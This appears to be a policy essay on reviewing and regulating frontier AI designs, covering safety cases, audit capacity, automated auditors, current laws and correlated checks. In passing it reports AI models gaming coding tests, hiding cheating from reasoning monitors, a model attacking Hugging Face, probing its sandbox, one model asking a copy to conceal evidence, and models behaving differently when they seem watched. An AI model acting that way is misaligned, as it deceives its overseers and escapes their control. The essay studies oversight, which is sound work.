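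### Reading a model's reasoning

Reviewers can sometimes read a model's chain of thought instead of interpreting its weights. OpenAI researchers measured the benefit in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). A model they trained on coding tasks learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these attempts, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

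The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it continued to cheat but wrote much less about it. OpenAI looked for this kind of damage after accidentally grading its models' reasoning.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weak evidence that a model did nothing wrong.

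OpenAI has since reported that Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, which makes some of the access it has just granted less useful. Transluce will see models' unedited reasoning, and one of Apollo's four questions is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. If the newest models' reasoning is less informative, the assessors will need to rely more on records of what those models did and should expect to miss more.

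The change is also a reason to give a new model its own review. A safety case that relies on a monitor reading the model's reasoning could be sound for Sol but wrong for Astra, even with the same monitor.

### A safety case that missed the fire

Reviewers can also misjudge a hazard that they can see. The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 caught fire soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks. The duct had been part of the aircraft for decades, and the engineers who wrote the safety case had listed the compartment containing it as a hazard but analysed it badly.

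BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case. It left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's reports, and the Ministry of Defence's team also accepted the case. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

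The adviser could have read the reports and inspected an aircraft, so lack of access doesn't explain this failure. Haddon-Cave believed that careful work would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. If he was right, the Nimrod is evidence that individual review can work on a physical design. It is also evidence that an organisation can complete every stage of a review without anyone doing the essential part. A fault in a model's weights is much harder to see than a hot pipe, so people reviewing AI designs need to be even more careful.

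Reviewers with access to AI records may still have too many to read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at the company, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An assessor's report should therefore state which records a person read, which an AI system summarised, and which hazards remain unresolved.

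### A trial with real flaws

Planted flaws are convenient because the experimenters know what they planted. Nobody has a complete list of real flaws, so researchers can't directly calculate the share that reviewers find.

Researchers could start with designs that a company approved before discovering a serious fault, and give reviewers only the material that existed when the design was approved. OpenAI's long-running model and its sandbox would be a good candidate, as long as the reviewers hadn't heard what happened. Researchers would also include designs with no known serious fault, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms, and a second group would run standard tests on all the same designs for comparison. The trial would need to be fairly large, because if reviewers found 8 of 10 real faults, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

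For new designs, two teams could work separately and compare their findings. Suppose a design has *N* faults, and that team A finds *a* of them, team B finds *b*, and both find *m*. If B is no more likely to find a fault because A found it, B should find about the same share of A's faults as of all the faults:

*m/a ≈ b/N*, so *N ≈ ab/m*

If, for example, team A found 12 faults and team B found 10, and 6 were the same, the design would have about 20 faults. The teams would have found 16 of them, leaving about four undiscovered. But teams with similar training may miss the same faults, as the programmers of the anti-missile systems did. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate of remaining faults too low. Researchers would have to correct the estimate using faults found after release.

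The most convincing result would be a record of specific judgements that reviewers wrote down before release and later events confirmed. It would show that reviewers predicted most of the serious faults that users and developers eventually found, and that the designs they approved caused fewer serious incidents than comparable designs approved on test scores alone. METR's doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold is specific enough to include in such a record. No such comparison appears to exist for AI systems yet. It would require companies to disclose the faults their reviewers missed as well as those they found, and Transluce's current agreement would keep any faults in OpenAI's internal-only models out of the public count.

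## Whether individual review can keep up

Reviewers who are good at finding faults could still be too slow. Leading developers adjust their models every few weeks, so a team that needs four months to review a model may finish after it has changed. How much this matters depends partly on which changes need a fresh review.

### What counts as a new design

Strictly speaking, any change to a system makes a new design. No regulator could examine every one, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In an ordinary month, the maintenance agent's developer might make any of these:

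| Change | What could go wrong | What reviewers would have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the coding model | It writes harmful edits of a kind the monitor has never seen | The trial of harmful edits |
| Switch to a later checkpoint, a copy saved further into the same training run | Usually little, but a bad habit may have formed since the last copy | A shorter trial, plus a look at what training rewarded in between |
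| Add a tool that can change the customer database | The agent can now delete customer records | The argument about permissions |
| Tell the checking agent to "trust the official documentation" | A fake page gets past both checks | The argument that the checks fail separately |

The four words added to the prompt could do more damage than a month of retraining. A sensible rule would require a new review whenever a change might make a claim that the approval depended on false. A safety case helps because it lists those claims. The rule is easy to apply to tools and permissions but much harder for retraining, because Ye and colleagues found thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that changed a model's behaviour in some unrelated area. A developer would have to test the retrained model to find out which claims still held.

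Aviation regulators treat many new aircraft as changes to old ones. In *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Elwell (2019), the FAA's acting head, testified that the agency certified the MAX by amending a certificate it first issued in 1967. Boeing had designed 14 variations of the 737 since then. An amendment can still take a lot of work, but regulators start by assuming that most of the old design remains sound.

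### Clearance by similarity

American regulators of medical devices rely on similarity far more heavily. Under the 510(k) route, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The riskiest devices, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, in which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate, usually with a clinical trial. Even 510(k) submissions average over 1,000 pages, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

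Critics of the 510(k) route often cite recalls. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 for faults that could cause serious illness or death. Of these, 71% involved 510(k) devices and 19% involved devices with premarket approval. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many devices take each route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) supplied those totals for devices that reached the market by either route from 2008 to 2017.

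| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious class | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

The 510(k) devices made up 97% of recalled devices but 99% of all devices. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious kind of recall.

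The recall figures don't show that the fuller review is worse. The FDA reserves it for devices that can do the most harm, and more often requires their makers to keep studying them after approval, so more faults come to light. Dubin and colleagues also had to count a recall against the original approval even when a later modification had caused the fault. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through different reviews, but the FDA assigns the type of review by risk, so the figures can't settle whether clearance by similarity lets more dangerous designs through. They do show that the FDA clears about 2,800 devices a year by similarity, compared with 31 by full approval, and that most of the 2,800 are never recalled.

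Comparisons within the 510(k) route are more helpful, and they give more reason for concern about AI. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* looked at devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had cited more predicates, and among those whose newest predicate was younger. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of predicates was associated with an increase in the probability of recall equal to about 11% of its average. These are only associations, and a device that needs several predicates may be more complicated. But an AI agent often combines several models, and its predicates would be months old at most.

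Small differences between versions can also add up. Suppose the maintenance agent's monitor misses 2% of harmful edits, and each new version misses a tenth more than the one before. A reviewer might reasonably call any two consecutive versions equivalent, yet after ten versions the monitor would miss over 5%. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. A regulator would also need the power to disqualify a bad predicate. The FDA has used this power on 1,758 devices since 1976. An AI regulator might have to use it within days, because hundreds of approved systems could rest on the same faulty model.

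### Changes approved in advance

A maker can also ask for approval of changes it hasn't made yet. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker then needs no new submission for each change in the plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that such plans may be particularly useful for devices meant to evolve.

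The maintenance company might be allowed to retrain its coding model every month on new bug reports, as long as the model's tools and permissions stay the same. Each month, outsiders would write 1,500 new harmful edits, and the company would keep the old version if even one got past both checks. Twelve new versions a year would require one full review and 18,000 trial edits. Adding a new tool would fall outside the plan and require another review.

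This is probably the most promising way to review a system that changes often but keeps doing the same job. It suits frontier developers less well, because they train a new model largely to get abilities the old one lacked, and nobody can describe the effects of those abilities in advance. For example, OpenAI wanted its long-running model to keep working for longer. The model might have passed review under a plan allowing "greater persistence" without anyone asking whether it would also persist in looking for a way out of its sandbox. A plan for a frontier model would need a condition that ends the permission, such as a large jump on a capability test.

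### What a full review costs

Nuclear regulators have recorded how long it takes to examine a complex design. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent between 108,000 and 257,104 hours reviewing each of six reactor designs. The average was 179,395 hours, roughly what 100 people working full-time would do in a year. At the agency's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that would cost about $57 million.

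The FAA's figures for the 737 MAX are of the same order. According to its statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), the review took five years, 110,000 hours of work by the agency's engineers and test pilots, and 297 test flights. The hours exclude work by Boeing employees who checked work on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the agency had given 79 organisations that kind of authority, so aviation adds to its supply of reviewers by using employees of the companies under review.

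Reviewers spend some of their time on unfinished designs. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) describes the 42-month review of a small reactor from the company NuScale. NuScale applied before it had finished testing the valves of a new emergency cooling system. The tests led to numerous changes during the review, so NRC staff had to examine the new versions and repeat some analyses. Reviewers of an AI model would have the same problem if its developer kept training it while they worked.

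Reviewing a change to an approved design usually takes much less work. The NRC spends an average of 263 hours on a reactor licence amendment, less than two months' work for one person. Larger changes can still take years. NuScale later raised the power of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts, and NRC staff and advisers carried out a "delta review" of the differences between the two designs. NRC's *NuScale US460* records approval in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule but more than two years after the company applied.

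Delta reviews work only if someone can list what changed. An engineer can do that for a reactor, and for an AI agent's tools, permissions and instructions. But retraining may alter every weight in the model slightly, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a list of a trillion small differences.

Leading AI models are replaced much faster than reactors are reviewed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead on that index changed 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. At that pace, some 26 models would have held the lead during the NuScale review. An American executive order of May 2025 would make the NRC finish reactor reviews within 18 months, according to Utility Dive, but the lead would still change about 11 times in that period.

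The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because a model doesn't become safe or go out of use when a rival overtakes it. A late review is still worth having if millions of people use the model. The index also leaves out new tools, altered prompts and models that never took the lead. Reactor reviews may be a poor guide to how thorough an AI review must be, because a utility expects to run a reactor for decades and can't replace it quickly, while a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it in minutes if someone notices the fault in time.

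### Forty designs a year

Suppose developers produce 40 AI designs a year that are new enough to need a review, and each review takes six people four months. That is 24 person-months per design and 960 in total, enough to occupy 80 reviewers full-time. If a first round of tests selects only a quarter of the designs for review, 20 reviewers would be enough.

These figures are illustrative, but Apollo's pilot at OpenAI also involves six people for four months. The estimate allows about 3,600 hours per design, a fiftieth of the NRC's average. If each AI design took as much work as a reactor, reviewing 40 designs would require about 4,000 reviewers. Even 20 reviewers would be enough only if the work arrived steadily. If five of the ten selected designs arrived in the same month, they would need 30 reviewers at once, and two designs would have to wait.

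Eighty salaries would be a small expense for an industry whose largest companies each spend billions of dollars a year on AI, but finding qualified reviewers is harder. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team. If nobody on the audit team has run a reinforcement learning system, for example, nobody can properly audit the people who do. By that standard, six reviewers may be too few for even one design.

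The obvious candidates to review models already work for developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials consider such employees well suited to evaluating models, and that one recently left Anthropic for METR. It also describes complaints that some evaluators are too close to the companies they would police. A regulator that excluded everyone with such ties would have very few people left to hire. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. This would supply plenty of expertise, but competitors seem very unlikely to hand over their training records.

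When METR's staff moved into Anthropic, Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, he argued, and will spend most of their effort keeping up. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

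His arithmetic seems right. The NuScale review involved a 12,000-page application and more than two million pages of supporting documents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*. Six people reading 200 pages a day would read about 96,000 pages in four months, less than 5% of the total.

But Krell's objection is stronger against auditing a whole company than against reviewing one design, where reviewers can use a safety case to find the claims that matter most. The NRC drew a similar lesson from NuScale. Tracking 29 especially difficult issues helped, but reviewers who didn't know how their part affected the overall risk sometimes spent too much effort on it. Krell would still rather have METR inside Anthropic than not. He proposes judging the scheme by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable, which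 seems a fair test.

### Automated auditors

AI agents called automated auditors could do much of the reading. They search records, question a model or design tests for it, and report what they find. A developer can run thousands of copies at once. If these agents halved the human work, it would take 40 reviewers instead of 80.

AI systems may already do better than people on some parts of the job. In trials by Ye and colleagues, a leading language model beat human researchers at predicting the effects of training data. Results for whole investigations are more mixed. In *AuditBench*, several tools that worked well on their own did little to help an AI agent find hidden behaviours. The agent seems to have struggled to decide what to look for and how to interpret the evidence, and running more copies of it wouldn't necessarily fix that. Ryan Greenblatt's complaints about the agents that analysed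 the Hugging Face attack suggest a similar weakness.

An auditor may also share the blind spots of the system it examines. The anti-missile programs that AI agents wrote for Ron and colleagues often failed on the same inputs. An auditor that would have drawn the same wrong circle around three points is unlikely to flag that error in another model's work. Adding more auditors of the same kind would not make the audit much more reliable. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and an auditor built on Sol might agree to such a request.

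Using an auditor from a different developer should reduce the overlap, though capable models from different companies also tend to make similar mistakes. Reviewers can plant known faults in the records to see how many the auditor catches, and they can read a random sample of the records it cleared. But if people check 300 cleared records and find nothing serious, by the rule of three up to 1% of the rest could still have a serious problem, or 10,000 records in a million. A sample of that size would expose an auditor that often misses serious problems, but it would probably miss a rare fault that the auditor always overlooks.

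One clear advantage of automated auditors is that they can approach a model under many identities. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce that kept the tasks the same but varied the user's apparent identity. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, and newer models' reasoning no longer mentions recognising the user. A human reviewer could easily miss such a difference, but a program can send the same request under a thousand identities and compare the answers.

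### Making developers wait

The pace of AI is not fixed, as the discussion above assumed it was. Developers decide when to release a model, and a government could forbid them to release it until reviewers had finished, however long that took. The FAA took this position after the MAX crashes, when it told the Senate that it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline".

AI companies can wait when they choose to, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development. A White House official told Curi that companies worried about the danger have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". The official meant this as a reason to leave the matter to the companies. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that relying on their goodwill isn't enough. If the official is right that companies can slow down, that at least weakens the claim that a legal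 duty to wait would be unworkable.

Requiring developers to wait for review would create a queue. If developers submitted 40 designs a year and reviewers finished 30, after three years 30 designs would be waiting, a full year's work. Developers would probably respond by submitting fewer designs with more changes in each. That would relieve the reviewers, but each new design would be less like those they had examined before, and so harder to judge.

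Waiting for review also keeps useful systems from people who need them, and developers in other countries might not have to wait. Unless the rule covers internal use, waiting doesn't protect anyone from a model that a company is already using internally. Longer reviews also might not find more problems. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk medical devices with premarket approval. Most of the features they could measure, of both the devices and the studies behind them, had no significant association with later recalls. A sample of that size could miss modest effects, and the researchers measured features of the evidence rather than how well anyone had reasoned about it. Still, the finding is a reason to keep some reviewers free to monitor systems after release instead of assigning them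 all to review before release.

Repairs are the most awkward case for individual review. Boeing sent the FAA a plan for corrected MCAS software on 21 January 2019, almost three months after the first crash. The second crash came on 10 March, and in mid-May Boeing still hadn't submitted the final version. Boeing caused much of the delay, but passengers kept flying on the faulty design while engineers worked on the correction. An AI developer should be free to withdraw a system, remove a tool or return to an approved version at once, and should have to wait for reviewers only before adding something. Repairs that retrain the model are harder to exempt from review, because they may only appear to work. A developer in a hurry could easily have thought that the OpenAI model that learned to hide its cheating had stopped cheating.

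## How the three ways are combined

A regulator whose reviewers can't examine everything in time could use standard tests for some questions, supervision of the company for others, and individual review for the rest. The FDA reached a similar conclusion from its pilot, in which appraising a company seemed likely to shorten individual reviews but not replace them. Supporters of a mixed system argue that the methods have different weaknesses, so one will often catch what another misses. This works only if the methods do fail on different designs and someone chooses sensibly which method to use for each question.

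### Choosing what to regulate

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, offer a rule for deciding whether a government should set the result a company must achieve, prescribe the method it must use, or supervise how it plans for danger. The best choice depends on how easily officials can measure the results that matter to the public, how similar companies are to one another, and how much they change over time.

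| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Set a result or prescribe a method | Set a result |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe a method | Supervise management |

American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover only samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much to follow one set of instructions. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore told each plant to list the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points where it would control them, and set a limit for each point. The department also kept standard tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so even this example of supervising management is a combination.

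In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for uniform tests or prescribed designs to be the main control. They would instead require companies to search for dangers in their own systems and plan how to manage them, and auditors or officials could check the plans. Uniform tests would still suit narrow products, such as car brakes that use AI. A fixed rule can also work where the danger and the remedy are both clear, such as a rule that a chatbot must offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm themselves.

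They cite studies finding that toxic pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan for reducing it, and that foodborne illness fell after the new food safety rules. These results are encouraging, but food companies already knew a lot about how to kill bacteria. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a company can generally find out how to achieve a good result more easily than the government can. That may be true of AI developers too, but it is less reassuring when the developers can't explain their own models.

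Supervision also fails if officials can't judge a company's plan or check that the company follows it. Coglianese and Lazer mention a 2002 government report that found meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the new safety plans. AI regulators would need expertise that is at least as scarce.

The rule doesn't exactly match the choice between tests, gates and individual review. Supervising management can mean checking a whole company's procedures (entity-based regulation) or judging its plan for one system, which is close to reviewing a safety case. Coglianese and Lazer add that a regulator can apply the rule separately to different parts of a problem, and this may be its most useful feature for AI.

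For the maintenance agent, a regulator could prohibit any agent from holding the password to a customer database, because that precaution is much the same in every company. The regulator could also measure the agent's hacking skill with a standard test. Neither method would reveal whether the monitor and the checking agent both trust fake documentation, so a reviewer would have to examine that part of the design. That would be far less work than judging everything.

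In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend a mixture that changes over time. Regulators would start mainly with broad principles and closely oversee how developers meet them, then write more specific rules as knowledge improves. The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that if these assumptions are wrong, more rules might be better from the start.

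### How Britain approves a reactor

British nuclear regulators have combined these methods for decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the company that will run a reactor and, separately, the reactor's design.

No company may build or run a reactor without a site licence. An applicant has to satisfy ONR that it has the staff, management and resources to run the plant safely at that location. The licence comes with 36 standard conditions that last as long as the licence does, so supervision continues after it is granted. One condition requires the company to control changes to its organisation that could affect safety, so it must consider the consequences before dismissing half its engineers, for example.

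A reactor's designer can also ask for a *generic design assessment*, which covers whatever would be the same at any British site. The law doesn't require one, but a company planning to spend billions of pounds on a reactor has good reason to want one. ONR's specialists work through the designer's safety case in increasing detail, while environmental regulators consider waste and discharges. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a confirmation that normally lasts ten years. The assessment of the French EPR, the design for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, began in 2007 and ended in December 2012.

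The EPR assessment revealed a problem that examining the operator would not have. In 2009, British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the systems that run the reactor normally were too closely connected to those that protect it in an emergency. A single fault might have disabled both, which is called a common-cause failure. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that doesn't use computers.

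A company with a licence and an accepted design must still write a safety case for its own reactor at its own site before it starts building. ONR also sets *hold points*, such as the loading of fuel, which the company can't pass without permission. Once the reactor is running, the company sorts proposed changes by their importance to safety, and the most serious may need ONR's agreement. The company also reviews the whole safety case about every ten years, and ONR can order a shutdown.

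These reviews include tests, but the test results alone don't determine the outcome. For software that a reactor's safety depends on, ONR expects evidence that the developers followed excellent practice throughout. It also expects people independent of the developers to check and test the finished program. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't make up for failing the other.

Britain hasn't had a major reactor accident since it introduced licensing after the Windscale fire of 1957. That is weak evidence for this combination, because such accidents are rare everywhere and many countries with different systems have had none either. The combination is also expensive. In November 2025, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and partly blamed complicated and overlapping regulation.

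An AI regulator couldn't spend five years on each model, but it could divide the work in a similar way. Sizewell C will use largely the same design as Hinkley Point C, so its reviewers can concentrate on the differences. A regulator might assess a widely used AI model once, then require every company that adds tools or safeguards to justify them. The maintenance agent's developer could rely on that assessment for facts about the model, but would still have to justify its own monitor. This approach would stop saving work if the model changed every few weeks.

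### AI rules in December 2026

Few AI rules yet combine the methods as fully as this. The table covers the main American rules and proposals, along with the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | Status on 1 December 2026 | Trigger | What outsiders can examine | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | Model tests, risk assessments, incidents | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
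| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Company safety framework, reports on models, incidents | No approval needed |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Safety framework, incidents | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July | Frontier developers; heavier duties for large ones | Much the same as in California, plus a yearly audit | No approval needed |
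| White House Accord | Voluntary | A company's signature | Internal controls, through an outside auditor | The company |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, audits, incidents | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Senate draft | Proposal with no published text | The most advanced models | Undecided | The government, subject to challenge in court |
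| Anthropic's draft | Proposal known from press reports | The most powerful models | Regular outside evaluations of company and models | A federal judge |

Most of these rules use size to decide who has duties. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the state's two triggers, one for the model's training computation and one for the company's revenue. California therefore combines a computation metric with the kind of company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. About five to eight companies qualify as large developers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. States and countries still disagree over definitions and scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The European and Californian computation thresholds, for example, differ tenfold.

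Once a company is covered, the rules mostly concern what it reports about its own safety work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer must publish a report with its risk assessment results before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It generally has fifteen days to report a safety incident, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). New York's legislature originally passed a bill to forbid the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban.

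Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law sets no standards of its own and has no strong requirement for outside verification. Illinois's law answers part of this objection by requiring yearly independent audits. Large developers must also normally send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

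However, *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own standards. A developer that promised little could therefore pass easily. In September, California adopted two more laws to set standards for outside audits and assessments, according to *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (MLex, 2026). Better auditing standards should help, but an auditor still needs a demanding safety standard to check the company against.

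The EU comes closest to individual review. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Officials can question the reasoning, though the developer doesn't need their approval before release. The EU's AI Act also mixes its methods for particular uses of AI. Coglianese and Crum point out that it bans a few practices but relies mainly on continuous risk management for high-risk uses.

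### Who can say no

The American proposals would go further than the state laws by letting someone stop a model, but only in extreme cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

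Anthropic's draft has a narrower test, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

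Both proposals shift the burden of proof from the developer, where individual review places it, to the government. A reviewer who found a safety case unconvincing would give the government little basis for acting, because that finding wouldn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. These powers are better suited to emergencies than to deciding whether an unfamiliar design is ready for release.

The Senate draft might come closer to giving the government power over ordinary releases. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the draft would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. The negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

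The scope of a shutdown power can matter as much as the power itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

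All the federal proposals could change soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that Representative Lori Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. Broadband Breakfast reports in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that her outline would let stronger state laws survive, but it had found no full text as of 29 November.

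In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests a different way to stop a model. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose their size, training data, tests and known risks. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register. Businesses would face penalties for buying unregistered models, so officials could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration, even if its developer was abroad. Someone would still have to judge when a model was dangerous enough to suspend. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check the registration of models they run only internally.

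### Three checks on one design

Suppose a developer's tests, an outside evaluator and a government reviewer each miss 20% of dangerous designs, and any of them can stop a release. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same designs, together they will still miss 20%, the same as one check alone.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of dangerous designs that each check misses, and *s* the share that all of them are bound to miss because of a common blind spot. If the remaining mistakes are independent, the share that gets past three checks is

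*s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))³*

With *m* at 20% and *s* at 10%, this comes to about 10.1%. The table shows what happens if the regulator adds or replaces a check.

| Illustrative arrangement | Dangerous designs that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.8% |
| Three checks with a common blind spot of 10% | 10.1% |
| Four checks with the same blind spot | 10.0% |
| Two checks with the blind spot, and one whose mistakes are independent of theirs | 2.2% |
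| Three checks that miss the same designs | 20% |

Adding a fourth check of the same kind barely helps, but replacing one of the three with a different kind removes nearly four-fifths of the false passes. This is the best argument for mixing methods instead of adding more tests or reviewers.

The arrangement of the checks also matters. In the example, every design goes through all three. If testers see only designs above a computation threshold, and reviewers see only those that a test has flagged, a dangerous design escapes when any one of the three checks misses it. The same independent checks would then let through 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, of dangerous designs. Screening designs this way saves reviewers' time but loses the protection of having several checks on one design.

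Giving every check a veto also increases false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly stops 10% of safe designs, independently of the others, together they will stop 27%, which is too many for systems that can do little harm.

### Why AI checks fail together

Checks by different organisations can appear independent but rely on the same questions. The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied contained no questions about evading human oversight. If a company, its auditor and a regulator all depended on those benchmarks, none would detect that danger. Legal triggers can also share a gap. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could fall outside both.

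The same evaluators work for several developers. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, for example, its reviews of both Anthropic and OpenAI may be too favourable. Automated auditors may share mistakes too, as the programs in the anti-missile experiments did.

Evidence supplied by the developer is harder to avoid. If a fault in a company's logging system leaves some of an agent's actions out of the records, the company's safety team, an embedded evaluator and a government reviewer may all conclude that the agent behaved well, even if nobody lied. The model can also lead them all to the same mistake, because a model that recognises tests may behave equally well for every tester.

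A regulator could reduce the overlap by letting one team collect its own evidence and another write questions no developer has seen. It could also measure the overlap by giving each team the same 100 designs with planted faults. If each team missed 20 and their mistakes were independent, about one design would get past all three. If 12 got past all three, three approvals would be much weaker evidence than they seemed. The result would apply only to the kinds of faults someone had thought to plant.

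### When everyone relies on someone else

A mixed system can also make each reviewer less careful. The developer may release a doubtful model because auditors will look at it, and the auditors may pass it because a regulator has the final decision. The regulator may assume that two groups of experts would have noticed any serious problem. In the example of three independent checks, if less careful review made each check miss 40% of dangerous designs instead of 20%, 6.4% would get through, eight times as many as before. A single careful check that missed 5% would be safer.

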